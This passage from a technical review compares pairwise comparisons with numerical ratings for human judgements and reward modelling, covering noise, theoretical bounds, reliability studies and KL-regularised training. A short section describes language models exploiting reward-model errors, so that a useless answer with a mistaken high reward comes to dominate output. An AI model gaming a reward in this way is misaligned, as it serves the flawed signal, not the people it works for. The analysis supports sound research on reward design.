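A comparison also keeps less information about the size of a gap as the gap gets wider:

| Gap, in units of s | Better item wins | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% |
| 1 | 84% | 44% |
| 2 | 98% | 13% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1.5% |

This is a serious loss if a developer needs to know how much better one answer is, but it matters less if they need only the order. To find the order, a majority vote takes about 1.6 to 1.7 times as many judgements as averaging the noisy gaps, even for the wider gaps in the table.

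If we assume that all pairs in a task are equally far apart, we can use the Mechanical Turk results to estimate which tasks meet the condition. For circles, the 6% error rate for comparing corresponds to a gap of 1.55 standard deviations of the comparison noise, while the 17% error rate for scoring corresponds to 0.95 standard deviations of the noise in the score difference. The variance for comparing is therefore about 38% of the variance for scoring, well under the required 64%. Piano notes also meet the condition, at 43%. Spelling is almost exactly at the threshold, while ages (72%) and distances (78%) fail. These figures are rough because real pairs are not equally far apart, but they suggest that a lower error rate for comparing often isn't enough to meet the condition.

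Shah and colleagues also became more cautious about this inference. In 2015 they concluded that comparisons had less noise than single scores (s < c). The journal version, *Topology-dependent Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, concludes only that s² < 2c². So s² could still be between 1.27c² and 2c², where comparing two items is more accurate than sorting them by their scores, but the two scores are more informative than the comparison.

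### What the theoretical bounds leave open

Shah and colleagues approached the same choice through *minimax* theory, which asks how small the error of the best method can be in the worst case. With n scores spread evenly over d items, this error is c²d/n per item, measured as an average squared error. With n comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the draft proves that it lies between

0.0008κ s²d/n and (5/κ²) s²d/n

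where κ = Φ(2B/s)[1 − Φ(2B/s)], and B is the furthest any item's value may be from the average.

Both errors depend in the same way on d/n, the number of items divided by the number of answers. If n is large enough, the choice between scores and comparisons therefore depends only on the noise and the range of values. A developer could collect a few judgements of each kind on items with known values, estimate the noise in each, and choose one kind for the whole project.

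The bounds are too far apart to be useful for that choice in practice. κ is at most 1/4. Even at that value, the most favourable one, the bounds guarantee that comparing is better only if s² is below c²/80, and that scoring is better only if s² is above 5,000c². These limits differ by a factor of 400,000, and between them the bounds don't show which method is better. If B equals s, comparing is guaranteed to be better only if s² is below about c²/10,000. The 2/π calculation gives a usable boundary because it considers only large samples and items of nearly equal value. The later versions replace the numbers in the bounds with unspecified constants and leave the exact boundary to future work.

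Shah and colleagues also pooled the answers of five workers at a time to estimate the true values. In the spelling task, the squared error was 0.358 for comparing and 0.350 for scoring. For piano notes, it was 0.444 for comparing and 0.508 for scoring. Both differences are small compared with the reported uncertainty. Comparing recovered the order better in both tasks, with rank correlations of 0.28 against 0.13 for spelling and 0.51 against 0.30 for notes.

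Comparing also seemed far better than scoring for distances, with a rank correlation of 0.55 against 0.09, but the result is doubtful. If workers' scores put 80% of pairs in the right order, pooling them should give a correlation much higher than 0.09, unless a few wild guesses dominated the average. The 0.09 fits the draft's 46% error rate much better, and it did not change when the error rate was revised to 20%.

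### Which pairs to compare

Comparisons have another disadvantage that scores avoid: their accuracy depends on which pairs the judges see. If judges compare 20 items only in a chain, the first with the second, the second with the third, and so on, the estimated gap between the first and last items is the sum of 19 noisy estimates. When the items are nearly equal in value, the variance of that sum is 19 times what it would be if the same number of comparisons were spread over all pairs.

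Shah and colleagues prove that the choice of pairs affects how fast the total squared error grows with the number of items. The error grows as the square of the number of items if the pairs connect them well, but at least as fast as the cube if the pairs form a chain or if only one pair links two groups of items. Comparing every item with one common reference achieves the slower growth, as do some sparse networks that need far fewer pairs than comparing every item with every other.

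They tested five designs with 140 new workers per task, using circles, ages and distances. Comparing all pairs did best and the chain did worst, as predicted. Scores on a shared scale don't need such a design because each item already has a place on the scale.

### When biased ratings slow learning

The calculations so far assumed that scores were noisy but otherwise correct. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, also let ratings distort the true values. Their learner must use a fixed set of human judgements to choose the best available answer to each prompt. They assume that the average rating h(r) increases with the true value r, so the best answer still has the highest average rating.

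In the main example, an answer with true value r, between 0 and 1, gets an average rating of h(r) = r². Answers worth 0.1 and 0.2 get average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, so the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03. With the same noise, detecting the smaller gap takes about 11 times as many ratings.

Ji and colleagues prove that a learner who treats such ratings as true values can lose out in two ways:

- If the data cover some answers poorly and the noise has heavier tails than a normal curve, a standard cautious method may keep choosing worse answers however much data it gets. The method subtracts a penalty from the average rating of answers it has seen rarely, but a penalty based only on the variance can be too small for such noise.
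- Even if the data cover every answer equally, the loss from choosing worse answers may shrink only with the fourth root of the number of ratings. Halving it then takes 16 times as many ratings.

If comparisons follow an undistorted Bradley-Terry model and cover the best answers well enough, the loss shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of comparisons, so halving the loss takes four times as many.

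These results favour comparisons when ratings are strongly biased, but they describe worst cases. Squaring the values can also widen the gap between two good answers. Answers worth 0.8 and 0.9 get average ratings of 0.64 and 0.81, which would make it easier to choose between them if the noise stayed the same. The guarantee for comparisons also contains a very large constant. With 100 combinations of prompt and answer and values from 0 to 1, it multiplies the bound by about 22,000, so the faster rate may not be very informative for a dataset of ordinary size.

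More importantly, the advantage depends on assuming that comparisons are free of the bias in the ratings. Ji and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with comparisons based on the same distorted values h(r). For two answers to a single prompt, they prove that

(ratings needed) / (comparisons needed) < 0.25σ²

where σ² measures the noise in the ratings. Ratings then need fewer samples whenever σ² is at most 4. On a scale from 0 to 1 that is an enormous amount of noise, with a standard deviation of 2. The Fisher information calculation gives a stricter limit of about 1 for nearly equal answers with normal noise, but few real ratings would be noisy enough to exceed even that.

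The result is weaker evidence against comparisons than it seems, because the model also assumes that comparisons are very noisy. Under Bradley-Terry with values from 0 to 1, the best possible answer beats the worst only 73% of the time. Judges who pick the better answer more reliably would need fewer comparisons.

Ji and colleagues conclude from the success of methods based on comparisons that human comparisons probably have less bias and noise than ratings. That seems plausible, but the success is indirect evidence, as it could also be due to better training methods or larger datasets. Studies in which people give both comparisons and ratings are a better test.

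### Agreement between people

When the same people judge the same items both ways, they usually agree with each other more when comparing than when rating. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts assigned to each of three categories. They rated every painting on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, and compared pairs of the same paintings after two days' rest. *Kendall's W*, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.

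However, each expert's ranking from comparisons used 612 pairs, while the ranking from ratings used only 50 ratings per quality. Converting the ratings into verdicts on the same 612 pairs makes the test fairer. All five experts then agreed on 42.4% of pairs when comparing and 28.7% when rating. *Fleiss' kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for ratings. Comparisons still produced more agreement, but only modestly, and the experts already knew the paintings by the time they compared them.

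*Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets* (2023) also found that crowdworkers marking students' short answers were right more often when they compared answers (86%) than when they put each of the same answers into a category (73%). These figures are not directly comparable, because a marker who is too generous to two answers may put both in the wrong category but still choose the better one. Agreement was also higher for comparisons, at 0.80 rather than 0.66 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that allows for chance.

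In a small study of image captions, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people each made ten comparisons and ten ratings. On average, two people agreed on 95% of the comparisons, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.65. But the comparisons were easy, because most of the pairs differed by about two points or more on a five-point scale. Harder pairs would probably have produced less agreement.

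*Best-worst scaling* is designed to get more information from each question by showing several items, usually four, and asking for the best and the worst. If A is the best and D the worst, we know the order of five of the six pairs, all except B and C. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compared this method with ratings on a nine-point scale. Crowdworkers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases were, giving the same total number of answers under each method.

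Kiritchenko and Mohammad measured *split-half reliability* by dividing the answers into two random halves, scoring the items from each half separately, and correlating the results. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The difference was much larger for positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlations were 0.79 and 0.17 respectively. Workers also changed their own ratings 37% of the time when they rated a term again a few minutes to a few days later.

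Best-worst scaling matched the reliability of ratings with 30% as many answers. However, each answer covered four terms, so workers saw each term 12 times to match the reliability of ten ratings. The method saves time only if judging four terms together takes less than about 3.3 times as long as rating one, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure these times. The theory of Shah and colleagues (2015) similarly implies that choosing the best of a few items, instead of the better of two, improves accuracy by at most a constant factor.

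### What the extra agreement costs

Whether comparing is quicker than rating depends on how many comparisons each item needs. The painting experts took a median of 12 to 46 seconds to rate a painting on all five qualities, and 21 to 28 seconds to compare a pair. Because there were so many pairs, the comparisons took about 108 hours in total, while the ratings took about 7.

Ratings may well have been the better use of the experts' time. The ranking from one expert's comparisons had an average correlation of 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. The ranking from three experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.910 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings. Three experts needed about an hour and a half in total to rate the paintings in their category, while one expert needed about seven hours to compare them. This isn't a strict test, because the two correlations use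 different reference rankings and far fewer comparisons might have been enough.

In *comparative judgement*, teachers or other assessors compare students' work in pairs, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the results into marks. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) analysed 101 datasets from several disciplines and found that ten comparisons per piece of work are generally enough. For 150 essays that means 750 comparisons, since each comparison involves two essays. Assessors would look at each essay ten times, compared with twice under double marking.

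### Reliability figures that are too high

Comparative judgement often has impressive reliability figures, but the usual measure can be misleading. *Scale separation reliability* estimates how much of the spread in the fitted values reflects real differences instead of error:

reliability = (variance of the fitted values − average squared standard error) / variance of the fitted values

If the fitted values have a variance of 4 and the average squared standard error is 1, the reliability is 0.75.

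Problems arise when software chooses the pairs *adaptively*, matching essays that seem about equally good so far because close comparisons are more informative than obvious ones. An essay that wins its first comparisons by luck is then compared mostly with other early winners. If it wins half of those comparisons, it stays near the top, and it has few comparisons with weaker essays that could correct the mistake. The fitted values spread out too far, and the formula counts much of the extra spread as real differences in quality.

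*Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024) discusses simulations in which the assessment researcher Bramley showed that choosing pairs adaptively can inflate reliability, and re-examines a later study by Bramley and Vitello. In that study, 18 judges compared 150 English essays from the GCSE, an exam taken at about 16, with pairs chosen adaptively. One judge dropped out late, and the researchers excluded another who averaged one second per judgement and disagreed with the rest. The new analysis found strong signs that the original estimates were biased, especially for the adaptive data, because the fitting method did not pull extreme values towards the middle strongly enough. The way the analyst fits the model can therefore inflate reliability too.

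A more direct check is to split the judges into two groups, fit a separate scale for each, and correlate the two. Kinnear and colleagues concluded that scale separation reliability can stand in for agreement between judges, but that researchers should require at least 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) is more critical of the measure, pointing out that researchers borrowed it from test theory, where the models have different parameters. It recommends measures based on how uncertain the ranking itself is.

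### People judging chatbot answers

For language models, the study by Bansal and colleagues is still one of the more direct tests, because it collected both ratings and comparisons of the same answers. Human annotators gave the two answers equal ratings in 40.8% of 500 pairs, but called them equal in only 30.9% when comparing. They therefore chose a preferred answer more often when comparing, although this doesn't show that the extra choices were right. When the ratings favoured one answer, the comparison agreed more often than not.

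Ties and careless mistakes do not explain all the disagreements between ratings and comparisons. Bansal and colleagues asked annotators to explain some of the conflicting judgements, and the explanations suggested that people had preferred different things when rating and when comparing. Seeing two answers side by side may help people judge the same quality more precisely, or it may draw everyone's attention to an obvious difference, such as length. Either would increase agreement among annotators. The circles and piano notes had correct answers, which showed that people who compared them were more accurate. Most judgements of a chatbot's helpfulness can't be checked this way.

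## What ratings on an unknown scale still tell us

An organisation often has ratings already and can't go back to ask for comparisons. If every judge rated several items, the organisation can at least keep each judge's ranking, which doesn't depend on how that judge uses the scale. Many researchers believe that only the ranking is worth keeping. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, collect statements of this belief, including one that calls an isolated rating of 7 out of 10 "potentially useless". They also quote John Langford, program chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, who found that adjusting scores for differences between reviewers was generally "significantly harmful".

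Wang and Shah prove that ratings contain information about which item is better even when each judge rates only one item. This contradicts the belief that only each judge's ranking is informative, since a judge who rates one item gives no ranking.

### A rule that beats a coin toss

Suppose two judges rate two items, one each, and a coin toss decides who rates which. Nobody knows anything about either judge's reporting scale except that it is strictly increasing. Anyone who guesses which item is better without using the scores will be right half the time.

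Wang and Shah's rule picks the item with the higher score with probability

(1 + w(gap)) / 2

where the gap is the difference between the two scores, and w is any strictly increasing function with values from 0 up to, but not including, 1. One choice is w(g) = g/(1 + g). When the gap is tiny, the rule is close to a coin toss. When it is large, the rule usually picks the higher score.

Suppose a lenient judge scores an item of value x as 0.6 + 0.4x, while a strict judge scores it as 0.4x. The better of two items has a value of 0.8 and the worse has a value of 0.3.

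| Who rates the better item | Score of better item | Score of worse item | Gap | Chance the rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 72% |
| Strict judge | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 36% |

Both rows are equally likely, so the rule is right about 54% of the time. Always picking the higher score is right only 50% of the time, because the lenient judge gives the higher score in both rows.

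The rule works because the gap is larger in the row where the higher score belongs to the better item. Leniency contributes 0.6 to the gap and quality 0.2. These add when the lenient judge has the better item and partly cancel when the strict judge has it.

The same thing happens with any two increasing scales f₁ and f₂. Let a be the better value and b the worse one. The better item's lead over the other is f₁(a) − f₂(b) under one assignment and f₂(a) − f₁(b) under the other. The sum of these leads is

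[f₁(a) − f₁(b)] + [f₂(a) − f₂(b)]

Both brackets are positive because both scales are increasing, so if one lead is negative, the other must be positive and larger in size. The rule therefore either favours the better item under both assignments, or favours it more strongly under one than it favours the worse item under the other. In either case, its average chance of being right is above one half for every pair of scales.

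No deterministic rule can guarantee this. Always picking the higher score fails with the two judges above. Any other deterministic rule must sometimes pick the lower score, and it fails if both judges share a scale that produces those scores. For example, a rule that picks the higher score when the gap is above 0.6 and the lower score otherwise would be right in both rows of the table. But if both judges reported the true values, 0.8 and 0.3, the gap would be 0.5 and the rule would always be wrong.

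### Cover's two-envelope problem

The result is closely related to a game that the information theorist Thomas Cover described in 1987, a version of the *two-envelope problem*. One player writes two different numbers on slips of paper. The other picks a slip at random, looks at it, and guesses whether its number is the larger one. *Anna Karenina and The Two Envelopes Problem* (2020) quotes Cover's reaction to the possibility of guessing correctly more than half the time: "It seems absurd that he can do better."

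The second player can do better by drawing a random number of their own, say from a normal curve, and guessing "larger" whenever the number on the slip is above it. Gnedin (2016), in *Guess the Larger Number*, explains why. If the random number falls above or below both slips, the guess is right half the time. If it falls between them, the guess is certain to be right, and this has some chance of happening whatever the two numbers are. *A Generalized Cover's Problem* (2018) puts the strategy in a more general form, in which the player guesses "larger" with probability F(x) after seeing x, for any strictly increasing F. If the smaller number is s and the larger is l, then

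P(right) = 1/2 + (F(l) − F(s)) / 2

The rating problem becomes this game if we subtract the strict judge's score from the lenient judge's. The difference is 0.80 if the lenient judge has the better item and 0.40 if not, and the coin toss decides which we see. With any two increasing scales, the difference is larger when the first judge has the better item, so deciding which item is better is the same as guessing whether we see the larger difference. Wang and Shah's rule picks the lenient judge's item with probability 0.722 at a difference of 0.80 and 0.643 at 0.40, for which the formula again gives 54%.

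### How much the advantage is worth

The guesser's advantage over chance can be arbitrarily small. In one of Gnedin's examples, the first player chooses at random among pairs of neighbouring whole numbers. With 100 pairs, from (1, 2) to (100, 101), no strategy can be right more than 50.5% of the time, and more pairs bring the limit closer to 50%. Restricting the numbers to a short interval, such as a rating scale from 0 to 1, doesn't help the guesser, because the first player can fit all of them into it without changing their order.

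If the two judges above had used the scales 0.6 + 0.1x and 0.1x, the rule would have been right 51% of the time. Multiplying the original scores by 100 makes both gaps so large that w is close to 1 for each, and the rule is then right only 50.3% of the time. The rule still beats guessing, but choosing a good w requires some idea of how the judges use the scale, which we assumed was unknown.

The rule is also less accurate than picking the higher score when the judges are well calibrated. In a simulation, Wang and Shah drew both values at random between 0 and 1 and had the judges report them exactly. With w(g) = g/(1 + g), the rule made about a quarter fewer errors than guessing, so it was right a little over 60% of the time. Picking the higher score would have been right every time. When one judge added 1 to every score, the rule made about 9% fewer errors than guessing, while picking the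 higher score was no better than guessing.

The guarantee holds only if the assignment is random. If an editor always sent the better paper to the strict judge, the rule would be right only 36% of the time in the example. The scores must also agree with the judge's own ranking, although Wang and Shah extend the result to noisy scores. They had in mind peer review and laboratory tests, where judges take their time, and they warn that people doing quick online tasks may give scores that contradict their rankings. Bansal and colleagues found many such contradictions in judgements of chatbot answers, so this condition may be hard to meet there.

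A coin toss is also a very weak baseline, used here only because neither judge saw both items. If either had, one comparison would have shown which item is better, since the basic model has no noise. Wang and Shah refuted the claim that scores on unknown scales contain nothing beyond a ranking, but this example gives no reason to collect scores when comparisons are available.

### From two judges to many

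In an A/B test, each judge sees only one of two versions of something, such as a web page. Wang and Shah prove that the usual ways of choosing a winner, such as the higher mean or the higher median, do no better than guessing for some sets of scales, however many judges take part. For example, if one judge has an enormous upward bias, whichever version that judge sees will have the higher mean. Wang and Shah instead pair up judges who saw different versions, apply the randomised rule to each pair, and take a majority vote. This method beats guessing for every set of scales.

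That guarantee can mean much lower accuracy in ordinary cases. Suppose there are 101 pairs of judges, each with the lenient and the strict judge from the example. The majority vote would be right about 79% of the time. Comparing the two mean scores would be right more than 99.9% of the time, because random assignment gives each version a similar share of lenient judges. The mean is much better unless a few judges might have extreme scales.

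The extension to ranking is more interesting because the competing method has comparisons to use. Each judge scores two items from a longer list, and there are too few judges to cover every pair. Wang and Shah start with an order that agrees with every judge's ranking. They then use scores only to order neighbouring items that could swap places without contradicting any judge. For each such pair, their method takes one score for each item, from different judges, and applies the randomised rule.

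If every true order is equally likely beforehand, this method is more likely to recover the complete order than any method that uses only the rankings. In simulations it also put more pairs in the right order, but the improvement shrank as the list grew because the method only swaps neighbours.

These results are for scores on a continuous scale. With only a few possible ratings, two items may get the same score under both assignments, and Wang and Shah can then sometimes guarantee only that their method is no worse than using rankings.

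*Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) shows how much information about a ranking coarse ratings can lose. In its model, judges agree on the order of the items and make no mistakes, but each gives a thumbs-up only to items above a personal threshold that nobody else knows. A judge's ratings can separate two items only if the threshold falls between them. Differences in strictness are therefore useful, because if all judges had the same threshold, even a million of them could sort the items into only two groups.

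Even with varied thresholds, the number of judges needed to rank n items almost perfectly grows in proportion to n², while the number of comparisons needed to sort them grows in proportion to n log n. For 100 items, their formula implies that 10,000 judges would typically leave about one pair of neighbours unsorted, if thresholds and item values have the same distribution. A standard sorting method would sort all 100 with fewer than 600 error-free comparisons. Finer scales or thresholds known in advance would narrow the gap, but the result is a good reason not to rely on thumbs-up ratings alone for a detailed ranking.

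### A rating as a comparison with a threshold

The same idea of a threshold makes it possible to learn from ratings and comparisons together. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, propose a model called SCoRa, short for "Scoring from Comparisons and Ratings". It treats a rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary item whose value is the threshold. For thumbs-up ratings, and apart from the choice of unit, this gives

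P(thumbs-up for i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(vᵢ − v₀)))

where vᵢ is the item's latent value and v₀ is the threshold, which the model learns from the data. If the threshold is 0.5, the three Moon answers, with values of 2, 1 and 0, get a thumbs-up 82%, 62% and 38% of the time. Comparisons between real items follow the same curve with another item's value in place of v₀. SCoRa also has versions for ratings with more than two levels and for comparisons that report how much better one item is.

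Fageot and colleagues prove three things about the fitted values:

- There is exactly one best fit, because the loss is strictly bowl-shaped once the model includes a mild preference for values near zero.
- Raising an item's rating never lowers its estimated value relative to the threshold, and making a comparison more favourable to an item never shrinks its estimated lead over the other item.
- Adding, removing or changing one judgement can move the estimates only by a limited amount, provided that ratings and comparisons have a maximum size.

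None of this solves the problem of unknown scales, because SCoRa uses a single threshold for every judge. If strict judges rate the better items, the model will underestimate those items unless comparisons correct the error.

Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019), in *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, developed a probabilistic model that combines comparisons and ratings. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) merges image datasets whose ratings run from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100. It fits a separate straight line for each dataset to relate ratings to the quality scale obtained from comparisons. Comparisons can therefore help reveal the reporting scale, but a straight line is a strong assumption, and using one line per dataset ignores differences between judges.

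A more cautious design uses only the order of the ratings. In *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026), people first rate images on a four-level scale of damage relative to an original. The ratings fix the order between levels. People then compare only the images whose order is still unclear, which refines the order within each level. This method doesn't depend on the spacing of the levels, but a careless rating can put an image in the wrong level, and the later comparisons won't correct it.

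### When a mixed budget does better

Mixing ratings and comparisons is most useful when ratings are cheap and the best items matter most. Suppose the threshold is 0 and two excellent items have values of 6 and 5. Under the formula above, they get a thumbs-up 99.8% and 99.3% of the time. Separating them by two standard errors would take about 2,000 ratings of each, but only about 15 direct comparisons, since the better one wins 73% of the time. A few ratings are enough to tell either of them from an item with a value of −3, so comparing them with that item would waste money.

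Fageot and colleagues tested mixtures of ratings and comparisons on simulated data with 100 items. When a comparison cost the same as a rating and they chose items at random, ratings alone, comparisons alone and an even split gave nearly the same accuracy, with comparisons slightly ahead.

They then made a comparison cost three or eight times as much as a rating, gave a few items extremely high values, and counted errors on the best items much more heavily. They collected ratings first, then concentrated the comparisons on items that the ratings had placed near the top. Under these conditions, a mixture of ratings and comparisons beat either kind alone. In the most striking case, the model was also given which of five groups each item belonged to. Accuracy, measured as a weighted correlation with the true values, rose from about 0.6 with either kind alone to more than 0.9 with a mixture.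 Any split that gave each kind at least 10% of the budget worked about equally well.

That case needed the equivalent of 1,000 ratings per item, which few projects could collect. The accuracy measure is also unusual in that an item's weight grows exponentially with its true value. In these simulations, the best of 100 items was often more than ten points ahead of the next, so it had over 20,000 times the next item's weight. A correlation of 0.9 is therefore weak evidence that the method ordered, for example, the ten best items well.

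Goldberger and Rudi (2026) run a more practical test in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, with a budget equal to only four ratings per item. Their simulated judges were right 75% of the time when giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and 85% of the time when comparing items. After each answer, an algorithm chose the next question to help find the best few of 10 to 160 items. It used mostly ratings in the first half of the budget, then switched to comparisons between items near the cut-off.

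Loss here means the total value lost by choosing the wrong items. With ratings alone, the loss was between 1.34 and 15.9 times as large as with an adaptive mixture of ratings and comparisons. Comparisons alone did about as well as the mixture when a comparison cost as much as two ratings. Raising that cost to three ratings increased the loss by 57% to 167% for comparisons alone, and by 43% to 88% for the mixture. So the case for adding ratings depends heavily on their cost relative to comparisons. Splitting the budget equally between ratings and comparisons did worse than the adaptive mixture in 22 of 24 settings, by up to 29%.

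Goldberger and Rudi also ran the algorithm with wrong assumptions about the judges. In some tests, half the judges were stricter than assumed and half were more lenient. In others, all the judges differed from the assumption in the same direction, or their accuracy was different. The loss rose by no more than 27% in 16 of 18 cases. This suggests that a mixture can tolerate moderate differences in scale, though the judges were simulated and each item was equally likely to get a lenient judge.

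Comparisons also add more to numerical data when they are more reliable. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) studies a learner who sees pairs of numbers drawn from an unknown distribution and is told which number in each pair is preferred. With error-free preferences, halving the estimation error can take twice as much data instead of four times. Noisy preferences bring a much smaller improvement. The theory makes restrictive assumptions and its numbers are not ratings, so it is only a rough guide to what a developer could gain.

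Wang and colleagues' results with human labels also suggest that reward models benefit from training on both ratings and comparisons. For all three pairwise losses they tried, starting from the model trained on ratings raised the RewardBench score by 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points. The best model's gain over ratings alone was smaller, and every pair needed both kinds of label, so the experiment doesn't show that a mixture is the best use of a fixed budget.

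## What comparisons cannot say about size

Even if judges never make mistakes, their comparisons determine only the order of the items and each item's percentile, and the same percentiles fit any spread of values. Suppose we want to know what four people earn, and comparisons with a large sample of other workers put them at the 10th, 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles. The table converts these percentiles into earnings under two assumptions, both with mean earnings of $50,000. In the first, earnings are spread evenly from $0 to $100,000. In the second, they follow an exponential distribution, with many low earners and a long tail of high ones.

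| Percentile | Even spread | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | $10,000 | $5,300 |
| 50th | $50,000 | $34,700 |
| 90th | $90,000 | $115,100 |
| 99th | $99,000 | $230,300 |

With an even spread, the gap between the top two people is less than a quarter of the gap between the middle two. With the exponential curve, it is 1.4 times as large. Every comparison has the same result in both cases, so more comparisons wouldn't help distinguish them. Noisy comparisons contain some information about the size of the gaps, but using it requires the right link function.

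### Regression without matched labels

Anyone who knows how earnings are distributed can choose between those two columns. In *Uncoupled Regression from Pairwise Comparison Data*, Xu, Honda and colleagues (2019) study the case where a developer has a set of items, a separate list of labels and some comparisons, but doesn't know which label belongs to which item. For example, researchers might have an anonymised list of incomes and ask people which of their acquaintances earn more than they do. People may be more willing to answer that than to reveal their own salary.

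Assigning labels by rank is inaccurate when an item's features only partly predict its label. In this method, a model learns to rank the items, then the top item gets the top label, the second item gets the second label, and so on. If the features predicted nothing, the best prediction for every item would be the mean label, but this method would still assign every label from the lowest to the highest.

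Xu and colleagues instead reconstruct the squared error from the data they have. For a model f, an item X and its label Y,

E[(f(X) − Y)²] = E[f(X)²] − 2E[Y f(X)] + E[Y²]

The first term needs only the items and the last needs only the labels. The middle term seems to need matched pairs, but comparisons can sometimes replace it. An item with label y wins with probability F(y), its percentile. The winners are therefore a sample in which items with high labels are overrepresented, and the model's average output over them is

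E[f(winner)] = 2E[F(Y) f(X)]

If the labels are uniform from 0 to 1, then F(Y) = Y, and the missing E[Y f(X)] is half the average of f(X) over winners. If they are uniform from a to b, the missing term is b/2 times the average over winners plus a/2 times the average over losers. The method is exact for uniform labels because a label is then a linear function of its percentile.

For other distributions, these averages give only an approximation. A second method predicts each item's percentile and then converts it into a label, but this also introduces an error. Suppose two people with the same features are at the 50th and 99th percentiles of the exponential curve. Their mean earnings are about $132,500, but their average percentile, 74.5, corresponds to only $68,300.

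Xu and colleagues prove that no method can avoid such errors for every distribution. Their counterexample has two equally large groups of items, whose labels lie between 0 and 1, between 1 and 2, or between 3 and 4:

| | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 3 to 4 | Mean label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, both groups | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.83 |
| Case 2, first group | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1.75 |
| Case 2, second group | 5/12 | 1/6 | 5/12 | 1.92 |

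The overall distribution of labels is the same in both cases, and each group wins half of its comparisons with the other. Since the data look identical, any method must give the same estimate of a model's error in both cases. But a model that predicts 1.75 for the first group and 1.92 for the second has a smaller true error in case 2, so the estimate can't be right on average in both. If the top range were 2 to 3, the labels would be uniform, and both groups would have a mean of 1.5 in either case.

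The methods worked well on nine public datasets, with linear models and 5,000 comparisons each. On housing data, the mean squared error was 24.5 for ordinary regression with matched labels, 29.5 and 22.5 for the two new methods, and 110.3 for ranking the items and matching them to labels. But both the comparisons and the estimated label distribution came from the true labels. A developer who collects comparisons of chatbot answers doesn't have a list of the answers' true qualities, so these methods can rarely be used for reward models.

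### When the gaps change the result

Best-of-N selection needs only the order of the answers, but training a language model usually needs more. Developers commonly maximise

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the original model)

where the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model has moved and β sets the strength of the penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without such a penalty, training can collapse onto a narrow set of answers that exploit errors in the reward model. The best solution is

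new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose β is 1 and the original model writes the three Moon answers equally often. Three sets of rewards with the same order then lead to very different models:

| Rewards for A, B and C | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| 4, 1, 0 | 94% | 5% | 2% |

The rewards in the last row are the squares of those in the first, and changing β can't make up for the difference.

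Errors in the reward also matter more when they are large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that the KL penalty doesn't protect against errors with heavy tails. For example, suppose β is 1, all ordinary answers have a reward of 0, and the original model writes a certain useless answer one time in a million. If the reward model mistakenly gives that answer a reward of 10, the new model writes it about 2% of the time. If the mistaken reward is 20, the share rises to 99.8%, even though the useless answer ranks first in both cases.

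The gaps also affect how fast training goes. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish a reward model's accuracy, the share of pairs it puts in the right order, from its *reward variance*, how far apart it scores the answers the language model is likely to write. They prove a lower limit on training time that grows with the inverse cube root of this variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the limit ten times higher. Training can therefore be much slower with a reward model that orders every pair correctly than with an inaccurate one. The proof of that comparison uses a simplified language model with a separate parameter for each possible answer, but Razin and colleagues found similar effects in real models with up to 8 billion parameters. In some cases, training on an imperfect reward model worked better than training on the true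 reward, because the reward model separated the answers more clearly.

### Trade-offs between prompts

A developer may need to know whether an improvement on one prompt is worth a loss on another. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error, while a second leaves the error in but improves the wording of two other answers. The second model wins two of the three prompt-by-prompt comparisons, but the first is far better if the correction is worth 100 and each wording improvement is worth 0.2.

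Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm can always choose the best available model if it learns only which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The proof is short:

1. Take two models that differ on two prompts, with each model better on one of them.
2. Imagine two developers who agree on which answer is better for each prompt. One cares more about the first prompt and the other cares more about the second, so they prefer different models.
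3. Their comparisons of answers are identical, so the algorithm must choose the same model for both.
4. That choice is wrong for one of them.

More comparisons between answers to the same prompt would not help, but the theorem covers only that kind of comparison. If each developer compared the two complete models, a single comparison would show which one that developer prefers. The limitation therefore comes from what the judges compare, not from their reporting only an order.

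Ordinary training makes these trade-offs without information about what they are worth. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples while training a model with DPO. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

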